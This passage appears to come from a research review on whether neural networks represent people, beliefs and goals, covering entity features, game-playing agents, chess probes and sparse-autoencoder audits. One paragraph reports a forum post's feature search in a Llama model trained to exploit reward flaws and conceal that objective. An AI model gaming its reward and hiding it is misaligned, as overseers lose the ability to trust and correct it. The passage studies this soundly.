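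They scored each feature by how often it was active on known entities minus how often it was active on unknown ones. A feature active on 80% of known players and 5% of unknown players would score 0.75 for players. They then picked the feature with the highest minimum score across the four entity types, and reversed the subtraction to pick one for unknown entities. Both features were in the middle layers. The known-entity feature responded to LeBron James and "Yellow Submarine", and the unknown-entity feature responded to an invented player called Wilson Brown and an invented song called "Turquoise Submarine".

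These features affect what the model does. When Ferrando and colleagues added the "unknown" direction to the smaller Gemma's activations, the model refused to answer almost every question. When they changed its weights so that nothing could write to that direction, it refused much less often. Adding the "known" direction made it invent facts about Wilson Brown. The added vectors were large, about twice the normal size of the activations. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1.

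They also found part of the mechanism. Early attention heads gather the parts of a name at its last token, and later heads copy facts from there to the end of the prompt. The "unknown" direction weakens the later heads' attention to the name. This fits Yona and colleagues' finding that activating a cell at a single token can restore recall, although the two studies used different models.

Ferrando and colleagues describe the features as a possible form of self-knowledge, because they indicate what the model can recall. The features reveal very little about people, since the researchers deliberately favoured ones that respond in the same way to a basketball player and a song.

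### A record under a name, or a concept of a person?

A model trained only on physics texts would encounter "Newton" constantly, in the laws of motion, a unit of force and a method for solving equations. It could link all of these to the name without representing that Newton believed anything. It might even learn from similar sentences in textbooks to complete "Newton believed that light consists of" with "particles", while storing the belief only as another fact associated with his name.

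A concept of a person is more general. It represents Newton as someone who sees, believes and wants things, so the model can infer about him whatever it can infer about people in general. Suppose Newton leaves a prism in a drawer, and Halley moves it while he is out. A model with this concept could work out that Newton expects to find the prism in the drawer, even though no textbook mentions this.

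Entity cells and known-entity features look more like parts of a general system for storing records than a concept of a person, because they work in much the same way for Obama, Paris and *Star Wars*. The models could still easily have a concept of a person elsewhere in the network. Llama-3-70B can work out what Carla believes is in her cup without having any record of Carla, so tracking a person's beliefs doesn't require a record of that person. A filtered physics model might have detailed records of physicists but no ability to reason about what they believe.

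CLIP also has dozens of neurons that respond to emotions, including one that responds both to smiles and to the word "joy". Goh and colleagues point out that these neurons respond to cues associated with an emotion, which don't necessarily match what anyone in the picture feels.

Even in humans, who have a concept of a person, neurons that respond to particular individuals seem to encode little except identity. In *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025) had nine patients learn two stories about each of two people or places. Of the 33 units that responded more to one person or place than to the other, only one responded differently depending on the story. A decoder using all the recorded neurons could tell which person or place a story was about 84% of the time, but could tell which of the two stories it was only 46% of the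 time, where chance was 50%. The stories differed in time, place and events rather than in what anyone believed, so the comparison is indirect. Other researchers have found neurons in a different region, the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, that may represent other people's beliefs.

### Tests that could separate the two

One test keeps the name the same and varies what it refers to. A probe could learn to separate "Newton moved to London" from "Newton's method converges", and the experimenter could then try it on Kelvin, Halley and Tesla. What the probe detects depends partly on the negative examples. Gurnee and colleagues explain that a probe for politicians may detect political content in general if the negative examples are all people's names, or people in general if they are random words. To rule out a detector of famous names, the experimenter should include well-known things that aren't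 people, such as Jupiter, and people without names, such as "the night porter". The experimenter also needs to compare the probe with a classifier given only the words, because verbs like "moved" often indicate that the subject is a person.

Passing this test would show that the network distinguishes people from things, but not that it represents people as having minds. To test for that, an experimenter could fit a false-belief probe on stories about invented characters and test it on stories about Newton. They could also test the probe on the outdated laboratory inventory to check whether it detects missed updates rather than beliefs.

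Suppression would be even more informative. A researcher could suppress Obama's cell, then ask the model where he was born and where he would look for an object that somebody moved while he was away. If the model stores facts about Obama separately from its reasoning about beliefs, it should fail to give his birthplace but still answer the second question. Suppressing the activations that record who saw what should make it fail the second question but still give his birthplace. Both tests are necessary because a damaged model may simply fail whichever question is harder.

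Activating a cell could show whether it contributes the information that the entity it corresponds to is a person. The existing experiment can't show this because its prompt, "Who is the spouse of X?", already implies that X is a person. A different prompt, perhaps just "X is", would leave that open. The experimenter could then measure whether activating Newton's cell makes words like "he" or "believed" more likely than activating the cell for a well-known place does.

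No published study seems to have run these tests on named people. Yona and colleagues tested factual recall, Ferrando and colleagues tested recall and refusals, and the belief studies mostly used invented characters. The suppression test looks feasible now, because Yona and colleagues have published their code and a list of cells for Qwen2.5-7B, and some models of that size can follow simple stories about who saw what. The test would be harder to run on a physics model, which might fail the prism story only because it was not trained on stories.

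## Do game-playing agents represent other players' goals and beliefs?

Some game-playing agents encode where other players are likely to go and how well they play. There is much less evidence that these agents encode what other players believe.

Game-playing agents matter here because most of them were not trained on human text. A language model could learn about beliefs from the many sentences in which people explain each other's behaviour. If a network has only been trained to move around a grid or cook in a simulated kitchen, whatever it encodes about other agents comes from the task. If a task alone can teach a network about others, removing text about people from a model's training data may not prevent the model from learning about them.

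Most of these agents learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards. The chess models instead learned to predict moves from records of human games. Those records show the players' habits and mistakes, although they don't describe the players themselves.

### Built in, or learned unasked

Some researchers design systems specifically to model others, often with a separate module. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2025) describes two examples from 2018. ToMnet, from Rabinowitz and colleagues' "Machine Theory of Mind", used specialised components trained to infer other agents' internal states. In Raileanu and colleagues' self-other modelling, an agent uses its own policy instead of a separate model of others. It infers another agent's goal by finding the one that would have made this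 policy most likely to produce the observed actions.

A more recent system plays Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn rewards for serving soup. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) used labels from the game to train a network to predict which of several listed intentions a partner has, such as picking up an onion. The agent then chooses the cooking policy that best suits that partner.

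Modules can also represent beliefs about beliefs. Moreno, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Recursive Belief States in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define them in steps:

B⁰(i) = p(S | H(i))

B¹(i) = p(B⁰(j) | H(i))

S is the state of the world, and H(i) is everything player i has observed and done. B⁰(i) is what player i believes about the world, and B¹(i) is what player i believes about player j's beliefs.

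In one game, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. The first player can open a door or listen. Each time the player listens, there is a 50% chance of a growl that reveals the tiger's door. A second player, further away, hears the growl but can't tell which door it came from, and has to guess whether the first player will open a door or listen again.

If the second player's module learns from single samples of the first player's belief, it can't learn whether the first player knows where the tiger is, because "left" comes up half the time whether or not the tiger growled. If it learns from five samples at once, all five agree after a growl but only one time in 16 after silence (2 × 0.5⁵), so it can learn to represent the first player's certainty. This game tests whether the second player can distinguish knowledge from ignorance, but the first player never has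 a false belief.

In *ToM2Vec*, Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-8B to produce ten vectors matching the activations behind its partner's written reasoning. Its average Overcooked score rose from 94.7 to 106.7, about halfway to the 117.7 it scored when told the partner's actual intent and next action. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own, its score rose by 2.4 points to 11.3 out of 25.

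It is unsurprising that a network like this represents a partner's goals, because it was trained to model them. ToM2Vec also started with a model trained on a lot of text about people. An auditor can learn more from networks that were not trained to model others.

### Three agents and three landmarks

In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) trained three agents to spread out over three landmarks on a flat surface. The agents shared a reward for having an agent close to every landmark, and collisions reduced it. At each step, an agent received 14 numbers: its own velocity and position, and the positions of the landmarks and the other two agents relative to itself. Its network had two hidden layers of 128 units and no memory.

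After training, Matiisen and colleagues recorded 4,000 episodes of 25 steps each. For each step, they fitted a linear readout to predict the landmark where another agent would finish, and tested it on a quarter of the episodes. The readout was 50–70% accurate when it used the first hidden layer, compared with 33% for guessing. It was less accurate when it used the second hidden layer or the raw observations, and no better than chance when it used the agent's own actions.

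These results come from a modified training procedure, because the original had produced agents with fixed habits. The table shows one training run. The middle column includes only the 48% of episodes in which the agents covered all three landmarks. For the last column, Matiisen and colleagues replaced the other two agents with ones that each always went to its own fixed landmark, which left only one landmark free.

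| Agent | How often it took landmark 1 / 2 / 3 | Success when only landmark 1 / 2 / 3 was free |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% / 25% / 1% | 65% / 42% / 3% |
| 2 | 25% / 75% / 0% | 28% / 75% / 2% |
| 3 | 1% / 0% / 99% | 5% / 2% / 78% |

A readout that always answered "landmark 3" for agent 3 would be right in 99% of the counted episodes without using the activations. A constant answer would also be right about three-quarters of the time for the other two agents. The very high scores of the original readouts were therefore no evidence that the agents inferred each other's goals. Judging by the last column, they mostly didn't need to. Agent 3 almost always failed when its usual landmark was taken, even though it could see that another one was free.

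The modification shuffled the order of the agents at the start of each episode, so an agent could no longer assume that the first agent in its observations would go to a particular landmark. This removed the advantage of a constant guess, and the agents then did about as well with the fixed partners as with each other. Training several versions of each agent, a remedy its designers had suggested, did not close the gap between performance with fixed partners and performance with each other.

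### Could positions explain the rest?

The shuffled agents' networks still might not represent goals. Each network has no memory and receives only the other agents' positions, so it can't compute their velocities. But position alone may predict a lot about where an agent will go, because agents probably tend to go to a nearby landmark. The readouts beat chance from the first step, before the other agents' movements could reveal where they are heading.

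Raw observations contain the same positions, so their lower score might seem to rule this out. It doesn't, because a linear readout can't compare distances. Let b be another agent's position, and l₁ and l₂ the positions of two landmarks. The agent is closer to landmark 1 when

2b·(l₁ − l₂) > |l₁|² − |l₂|²

Both sides multiply observed numbers, which a weighted sum can't do but a hidden layer can approximate. If the first layer encoded only which landmark each agent was closest to, a linear readout would work better on that layer than on the raw observations. Even a layer with random weights might help somewhat.

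The information could also come from the observing agent's own plan. When all three agents finish at different landmarks, knowing one agent's target leaves two options for each of the others, so a readout that detected only the observing agent's target could be right about another agent 50% of the time. The chance-level result for actions doesn't rule this out, because an acceleration to the left doesn't indicate which numbered landmark is on the left.

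A nonlinear classifier given the 14 observed numbers, or a rule that always picks the closest landmark, would show how much of the readout's accuracy positions can explain. Fitting a separate readout for each target of the observing agent would control for that agent's own plan. Matiisen and colleagues reported none of these checks. They showed that the first layer makes another agent's destination easier to read, which may be all that the task requires.

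### Learning a partner's strengths in Overcooked

Mon-Williams and colleagues studied agents built from recurrent networks, which carry a memory of 128 numbers from one step to the next. The agent's partners differed in how quickly they could prepare ingredients and serve soup. The agent could tell its partner which of the two jobs to do, and its reward depended on cooking, with no bonus for modelling the partner.

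Mon-Williams and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict the partner's speed at each job from the agent's state. At the start of a game, these did no better than probes fitted to random vectors. Accuracy rose as the game went on, and it was highest for agents that had trained with many partners and could direct them. It was much lower for agents that had trained with the same variety of partners but couldn't direct them. The researchers conclude that the agents learn to model a partner when the task makes this useful.

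The probes also did better on agents trained with only one partner than on agents that couldn't direct their partners. Training with one partner doesn't require an agent to tell partners apart, so this result suggests that a recurrent network may pick up some information about its partner just by accumulating observations. An untrained recurrent network would be a better baseline than random vectors, because it receives the same observations. The probes also had an easier test than the agents, because they never had to work on a new partner. For each partner, Mon-Williams and colleagues used 16 games to fit the probes and four to test them.

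There is better evidence that the agents respond to a partner's abilities. In one experiment, the partner's strengths switched halfway through the game. Soup production recovered, and the agent moved its partner to the job the partner was now faster at. The agent's internal states also came to resemble those from games with partners of the new type.

Another version of the agent could sense only its own square and what it was carrying. After training with varied partners, it averaged 9.43 soups per game, compared with 5.8 for one trained with a single partner and 1.08 for one without memory. Mon-Williams and colleagues take this as further evidence of a partner model, but training with varied partners may also teach a way of cooking that works reasonably well with anyone.

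In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied a case between built-in and emergent modelling of other players. They trained an Overcooked agent to earn rewards and to predict the next state of the kitchen. This objective has no explicit term for the partner, but predicting the kitchen's next state requires some idea of what the partner will do.

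The agent's partners came from early, middle and late stages of their own training. A linear classifier on one example agent's internal state identified the partner's stage above chance, and its accuracy improved during the game. The classifier didn't work on an agent that had trained only with itself and without the prediction objective, but this comparison can't separate the effect of varied partners from that of the prediction objective.

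Zhang and colleagues also applied the classifier to games with people. Players it classified as late-stage reported the most experience with Overcooked on average, so it probably detects something more general than the quirks of artificial partners. It may still rely on the state of the kitchen, because a poor partner leaves pots empty and soups unserved. A classifier given only the kitchen state and the score would be the equivalent of a wording-only baseline. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the agent represents broad skill rather than a partner's specific intentions.

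### A player's rating from chess moves

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small transformers on 16 million games from the website Lichess. The models received only the written moves, not the players' ratings, and learned to predict the next character. Karvonen then fitted linear probes to predict White's Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, from activations between turns 25 and 35.

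The probe's average error was 150 rating points, compared with 215 for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. Like ELMo with random weights, the untrained network still passes on information about its input. Most of the games were also played at ratings between 1550 and 1900, so even a crude estimate is rarely far off.

Karvonen therefore tried an easier distinction, between players rated below 1550 and those above 2050:

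| Model | Trained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | 88.6% | 70.2% |
| 16 layers | 90.5% | 69.3% |

A probe on the untrained network already achieves a good part of the score, but training the network adds about 20 percentage points. This is good evidence that learning to predict moves made the players' strength easier to decode from the network.

To see whether this information affects play, Karvonen averaged the activations from 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average from 2,000 games by weak ones. Adding the resulting direction to the activations should make the model play better, and subtracting it should make it play worse. The 16-layer model played 5,000 games in each condition against the weakest level of Stockfish, a chess program:

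| Starting position | Unchanged | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

These win rates count draws as half a win. The drops in win rate are weak evidence, because almost any damage could make a model play worse, although it still made legal moves over 98% of the time. An arbitrary intervention is much less likely to raise a win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%. Karvonen chose the strength and layers that worked best, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gain.

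The random moves probably lead the model to predict the moves of a weak player. When Karvonen applied the rating probe to 4,000 games that began with random moves, it classified 99.4% as low-skill. Adding the skill direction restored much of the model's playing strength. These results are consistent with the model estimating how strong the player is, but also with it keeping a running tally of bad moves. Either would be information about ability, which a model could have without representing what the player wants or believes.

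### A prediction, a goal or a belief?

Suppose a probe on one agent's activations shows that another agent, B, will finish at landmark 2. The network may only be predicting B's movements. If it has stored a goal for B, that goal should stay the same when B's route changes. An experimenter could block B's route with a wall and check whether the probe still reads landmark 2 while the network's prediction of B's next move changes.

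Matiisen and colleagues can't make this distinction with their labels, because the labels record where each agent ended up. An agent that heads for landmark 1, finds it occupied and turns to landmark 2 is labelled 2, even though its goal was landmark 1 at first.

Showing that a network represents B's beliefs would require still more evidence. B goes to where it thinks the landmark is, which may not be where the landmark actually is. In the landmark game, however, every agent sees every landmark at every step, so B's beliefs about their positions are always true. No probe in that game could distinguish B's beliefs from the actual positions, however well the network modeled B. A cook's speed and a chess player's rating are not beliefs, so probing for them doesn't test this either.

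Chess offers something closer to a false belief, because weak players overlook threats. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a transformer that predicts the move a human of a given rating would make. The rating is an input, so the network doesn't have to infer it. They selected about 1.1 million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder at the lowest rating and the best move at higher ones.

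Linear probes tested Maia-2's activations for 172 chess concepts, such as an attack on an inadequately defended piece. Their average accuracy was about 96% and barely changed with the model's rating setting. Yet on positions involving these concepts, Maia-2 chose the best move only 14.4% of the time at the lowest ratings, compared with 89.4% at the highest ratings reported. When Jiao and colleagues retrained only the final layer, which turns activations into moves, the figure for the lowest ratings rose to 82.8%. A final layer trained only on activations from the highest rating setting still achieved 80.0%.

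When Maia-2 predicts that a weak player will leave a piece to be captured, its activations still contain information about the threat. A person predicting this mistake might think "she hasn't noticed that her queen is under attack", but Maia-2 could predict it without representing what the player has noticed, by giving threats less weight when the rating is low. One could look for such a representation by probing for whether a particular player will respond to a threat, with the threat and the rating held constant. The label would still be imperfect, since a player may notice a threat and choose a bad reply.

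### A false-belief test for game players

The landmark game could provide a cleaner test. B sees a target on the left or right of an arena, then enters a booth. The target switches sides while B is inside, and in half of the episodes B can see this through a window in the booth. Agent A watches everything and earns a reward for going to the side B won't choose. The reward matters because, in Mon-Williams and colleagues' experiments, information about the partner was weaker when the agent had less use for it.

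The experimenter would probe A's activations while B is still in the booth, so that B's movements can't reveal the answer. The label is the side where B should believe the target is. This is the current side if there is a window and the other side if there isn't. As with Noor's milk, a linear probe therefore has to beat a score of 75%.

Fitting the same probe to an untrained network would show how much of its accuracy comes from the observations alone, as would a nonlinear classifier given A's observations. The experimenter should also replace B with a cart whose preset route updates only if a signal reaches the cart. If the probe works just as well for the cart, it is probably detecting missed updates rather than beliefs. A could also learn the rule "no window means the old side", so some test episodes should give B a false belief in another way, perhaps with a decoy target.

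If the probe passes, the next step is to copy A's activations from an episode with a window into an episode without one. If A then goes to the side that would be right if B had seen the switch, that would show that A uses the information, provided the copied activations don't also include the target's position.

Researchers have tested whether systems trained to model others can handle false beliefs. Ni and colleagues report that ToMnets can infer false beliefs when the agents they observe see only part of their surroundings. Sivakumaran and colleagues report that ToM2Vec helps its language model on tests like Sally's. These results suggest that a network can learn to handle false beliefs when it is trained to model other agents' behaviour or reasoning. They don't show that playing a game for reward would be enough, and the experiments by Matiisen, Mon-Williams, Zhang and their colleagues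 did not test whether an agent represents another's false belief.

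## How can an auditor find concepts that nobody thought to look for?

An auditor can train a sparse autoencoder, which learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. The auditor can then examine which inputs activate each feature. This can reveal concepts that nobody had in mind, but it also misses many, and the labels people give to features are often misleading.

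Suppose the chemistry model's auditor fits probes for false belief, intention and deception, and none of them works. The model might still have learned that authors hedge a claim when they expect a referee to object. That is knowledge about minds, but the auditor probably never thought to label examples of it.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The method assumes that networks use superposition. A space with 4,096 dimensions has only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. A network can therefore represent many more concepts than its activations have dimensions, as long as only a few are present at once.

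Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used an autoencoder with two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths f, most of which are zero (the sparse code). The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction d and adds up the results:

encoder: fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

decoder: x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁|d₁| + f₂|d₂| + …)

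ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the encoder weights e, the directions d and the constants b and c to make the average loss small. The loss has one term that grows with reconstruction error and another that grows with the feature strengths. The second term pushes most feature strengths to zero, and λ controls the balance between the two.

As a toy example, take the activation x = (3.1, 4.1, 0.1) and a dictionary of three directions: "person" (1, 0, 0), "sadness" (0, 1, 0) and "chemistry" (0, 0, 1). Let each encoder vector equal its direction, each b be −0.1, and c be zero. The encoder gives strengths of 3, 4 and 0, and the decoder rebuilds the activation as

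3 × person + 4 × sadness = (3, 4, 0)

The squared error is 0.03 and the penalty is 7λ. A real dictionary has far more directions than the activation has numbers, and the directions come out of training without names.

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at each token. Most features don't duplicate individual neurons. For 82% of those sampled from the smallest dictionary, no neuron in an earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

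### Searching the dictionary

Nobody can read through millions of features, so an auditor needs a search procedure:

1. Train the dictionary on activations from a wide range of text.
2. Collect the passages that activate each feature most, plus a random sample of passages that activate it weakly, since the top passages show only the extremes.
3. Have a language model write a label for each feature from its passages. Then give a model the label and measure how well it predicts the feature's activity on new text.
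4. Group features whose directions are close together.
5. Compare activity between two sets of inputs, or between two models reading the same inputs, and keep the features that differ.
6. Steer or ablate the remaining features to test whether they affect the model as their labels suggest.

An auditor can carry out only the first four steps without knowing what to look for. In step 5, Templeton and colleagues mostly started with prompts about a subject they had chosen. They kept the features active on all of those prompts and discarded any that were also active on contrasting ones. They therefore found many of their best-known features by looking for a particular subject.

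Broader prompts are more likely to reveal concepts that an auditor didn't think to look for. When the researchers asked Claude about itself and discarded features that were also active on a similar question about the weather, the remaining features included ones for robots, consciousness, emotions, entrapment and ghosts. They warn that this doesn't show that Claude has feelings or is conscious, since it might use an emotion feature to write that it has no emotions.

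### Features for feelings and social situations

Besides deception and manipulation, the dictionaries contain many features that respond to people's feelings and relationships:

| Feature's label | Typical text that activates it |
|---|---|
| Sadness | Someone crying or mourning |
| Need to be alone | "I need to be by myself for a bit" |
| Inner conflict | "Wow, I am so torn" |
| Empathy | "I have braces, too" |
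| Sarcastic praise | Telling someone that they are obviously much smarter than everyone else |

The directions also have some meaningful structure. A group of features about balancing trade-offs lies near the inner-conflict feature, and a group about reluctance and guilt lies further away.

An appendix lists features for realising that a situation isn't what one expected, understanding a hidden meaning, watching someone without their knowledge, and inanimate objects that display desires. The first would be a natural starting point for an auditor interested in theory of mind, because someone who realises that a situation isn't what they expected has discovered that they held a false belief. But Claude wrote most of the labels, and few of the features come with tests of what they do.

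The evidence for the sadness feature is better. Templeton and colleagues gave the model an unfinished text in which John says, "I want to be alone right now", followed by "John feels". They removed each active feature in turn and measured how much this changed the model's preference for "sad" over "happy". The features for needing to be alone and for sadness had the two largest effects. The text contains no word for sadness, so the sadness feature evidently responds to more than such words. Its activation may still come from a learned association between "alone" and "sad", which doesn't require the model to represent John's state of mind.

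### How common must a concept be?

A dictionary can easily lack a feature for something the model can describe. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in their largest dictionary.

To see what determines this, they took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They gave the model each name, took the five most active features at the name's last token and had Claude write labels for them. A person then judged whether any label specifically picked out the concept. Concepts that appeared more often in the text were more likely to have a feature.

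The threshold depended on the number of "alive" features, meaning those that were active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. A concept had a 50% chance of having a feature at a frequency slightly below one divided by that number. The published figures imply these approximate thresholds:

| Dictionary size | Share of features alive | Number alive | Frequency for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
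| 1 million | 98% | 1.0 million | Once in 1 million tokens |
| 4 million | 65% | 2.7 million | Once in 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 35% | 12 million | Once in 12 million tokens |

By this rule, a dictionary would need about a billion alive features to include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. If referees' likely objections come up once in 50 million tokens of chemistry text, even a dictionary with 34 million features would probably have no feature for them.

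The auditor could try to fix this by training the dictionary on text with more passages about people. It's unclear whether that would work. Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries on text much like Claude's own training data, so we can't tell from their experiment whether a concept has to be common in the model's training data, the dictionary's, or both. They also tested only concepts with single-word names, so the rule is only a rough guide to concepts like false belief, which a text can involve without using any particular word for it.

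A dictionary's reconstruction can contain information about a concept even if the dictionary has no feature for it. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, the features "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" could together identify New York City. An auditor reading labels one at a time would overlook such a combination.

### Features that detect cue words

A feature may be more active in one set of texts than in another yet have little to do with the concept that separates them. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested features that distinguish written-out reasoning from other text. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, the researchers selected the 100 features with the largest difference. They then inserted a few words associated with each feature, such as "wait", into text without reasoning.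 This activated 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination.

For each of the remaining features, a language model wrote text that contained no reasoning but still activated the feature, and paraphrased real reasoning so that the feature stayed inactive. No feature met all of Ma and colleagues' criteria for representing reasoning itself.

The penalty on feature strengths may contribute to this. Suppose every reasoning text shares a cue, which adds 1 to the activation along one direction. The rest of the reasoning adds a vector that also has length about 1 but varies between texts and is spread over 100 directions, so it adds only about 0.1 along each. With a fixed dictionary of perpendicular directions, the best sparse code shrinks every strength by λ/2 and sets those smaller than λ/2 to zero. If λ is 0.6, the cue keeps a strength of 0.7, while nearly all the small strengths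 become zero. Ma and colleagues' theorem implies that the code would preserve less than 0.3% of the squared length of the spread-out part.

This calculation is deliberately idealised, and a trained dictionary might learn better directions for the parts that vary. The criteria are also strict. They require one feature to track reasoning however it is worded, but a model could spread that tracking over many features. A search for false-belief features could still fail in the same way, by mostly finding detectors for the words "unaware" and "thinks". The auditor should insert those words into stories without a false belief before trusting a feature's "false belief" label.

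### A search for signs of concealment

An independent researcher's forum post shows how hard it is to interpret a contrast search. The researcher ran 3,573 pairs of prepared responses through a version of Llama 3.3 70B that others had trained to exploit flaws in its reward signal and to conceal that objective. The two responses in each pair followed the same prompt, but one concealed the objective and the other admitted it. The researcher averaged the layer-50 activations over each response and encoded the averages with a public dictionary of 65,536 features.

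Testing that many features at the usual 5% level would produce about 3,300 false positives. The researcher therefore divided 5% by the number of features to get a threshold of about 7.6 × 10⁻⁷, and reported that 43 features passed.

Chance can't plausibly explain 43 features, but differences in wording could. One of the features responds to stock phrases about being an AI language model, and another to praise for the user's question. The post doesn't report results from a classifier given only the words. On the same responses, the praise feature still showed about half the difference in the original Llama (0.0200, compared with 0.0398 in the trained model), although nobody had trained the original to conceal this objective. Another feature showed almost no difference in the original, so training probably changed how the model processes these texts.

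The post lists five of the features that supposedly passed, but one has a p-value of 4.47 × 10⁻⁶, which is above the threshold. The researcher didn't steer or ablate anything and presents the results as correlations. The 43 features are best treated as candidates for further tests, not as evidence that the model has a concept of concealment.

### What a feature responds to and what it does

An accurate description of the text that activates a feature may not predict what happens when someone changes the feature's strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature in Qwen3-1.7B that is most active when the model says it is not human. The model gave this disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Amplifying the feature moderately made the model adopt the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead of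 producing the expected increase in disclaimers, and amplifying it further made the disclaimers vanish. Only a minority of the philosophical answers were fully coherent, though a similar switch in a Gemma model was cleaner.

They also found that testing features one at a time can miss their combined effect. Suppressing any one of three Qwen features left recipes and repair instructions intact. In 7 of 72 cases, suppressing all three made the model fill its answer with placeholders. Random directions that distorted the activations by the same amount did this in 6 of 2,400 cases.

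A related problem is how to choose which features to test. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, point out that researchers usually pick features whose activity goes along with some behaviour, then expect changing them to change that behaviour. But activations on ordinary text vary only in certain directions. An intervention may push the model in a direction that ordinary text never explores, and no correlation can show how the model will respond there. The model's gradient can provide an estimate:

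predicted effect = average of (change to the activation · gradient of the output)

The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each number of the activation. Across four pairs of model and dictionary, predictions from gradients gave the correct direction in 91–97% of the cases where an ablation had an effect, compared with 17–35% for predictions from a linear probe. This may be partly because a probe that reads only the last token predicts no effect for a feature that was active only on earlier tokens.

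Templeton and colleagues had seen the same pattern on a small scale. In the John example and a question about the basketball player Kobe Bryant, the effect of ablating a feature correlated at 0.81 with the gradient estimate but only 0.12 with the feature's activation. An auditor who examines only the most active features will therefore often miss the ones that most affect the answer.

Some features affect a model's output, but not in a consistent way. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same feature from Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and compared how the model's output changed. The changes rarely pointed in one direction. They were especially scattered for features involved in operations such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, because the right output depends on which word that is.

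This is a particular problem for finding representations of belief. The order tags that Prakash and colleagues found in Llama also help the model retrieve whatever drink the story mentions. A feature for such a tag would produce "coffee" in one story and "tea" in another, so an auditor who expected a single effect could wrongly dismiss it.

### Absorption, splitting and lost information

The penalty on feature strengths can also leave gaps in what a feature responds to. Add a fourth direction, "sad person", to the toy dictionary and let it equal (0.6, 0.8, 0). Then

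5 × sad person = (3, 4, 0)

This gives the same reconstruction as 3 × person + 4 × sadness, but the penalty is 5λ instead of 7λ, so training favours it. The "person" feature would then be inactive whenever the person is sad. Researchers call this absorption, because the specific feature replaces the general one in some cases. An auditor reading the passages that most activate "person" would find only passages about people and have no reason to suspect that the feature misses sad people.

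Splitting occurs when a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones. Templeton and colleagues' smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. A general feature for false belief might split into features for misinformed buyers, deceived generals and corrected scientists. Each of these cases is rarer than false belief as a whole, so some may be too rare to get a feature. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen cite Leask and colleagues' finding that no set of basic features stays the same across dictionary sizes.

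The dictionary leaves out some of the information in the activations. Templeton and colleagues' reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, and a concept in the unexplained part has no feature for an auditor to find. They also studied only one layer, and they think it quite likely that the model has orders of magnitude more features than they found. With their methods, finding all the features in every layer would take far more computing power than training the model did.

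Researchers could measure how often a feature's label fitted the text that activated it, but had more trouble measuring how often the feature activated on text that fitted the label. An auditor needs the second measurement to conclude that a concept is absent, because a feature can have an accurate label and still fail to activate on much of the text that fits it.

### Are ordinary probes better?

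When an auditor already has labels, ordinary probes are often at least as good as dictionary features. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen summarise several studies that are sceptical of these features. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) found no advantage in fitting classifiers to a few of them, and Wu and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods steered models better than features did. Karvonen and colleagues (2025) found that dictionaries that scored better on the usual training measures weren't necessarily more useful in practice.

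Hoang and colleagues describe an experiment in which Korznikov and colleagues (2026) froze parts of an autoencoder at random values. It performed about as well as a fully trained one at classifying inputs and changing the model's answers, so success on those tasks is weak evidence that training discovered the model's own concepts.

Arad and colleagues (2025) found that some features mainly detect patterns in the input, others have an understandable effect on the output, and few do both. Steering should therefore work better than results from the usual selection methods suggest if features are chosen by their effects on the output.

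The other reply is that finding a concept is a different task from detecting one that somebody has already named. Templeton and colleagues expected features to be useful mainly for revealing concepts nobody had thought to specify. They also compared seven features with directions for the same concepts, each calculated from one or two examples and contrasting examples. Both methods worked for two concepts, but only the features worked for the other five. The comparison favoured the features because the researchers had chosen cases where steering with features already worked. With larger labelled datasets, the directions might also have matched the features.

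The argument about discovery is more convincing for audits, because the dictionary can suggest a hypothesis even if a probe is better for testing it. If a feature suggests that the chemistry model has learned about referees' objections, the auditor can write labelled examples, fit an ordinary probe and compare it with a classifier given only the words.

### Describing activations in words

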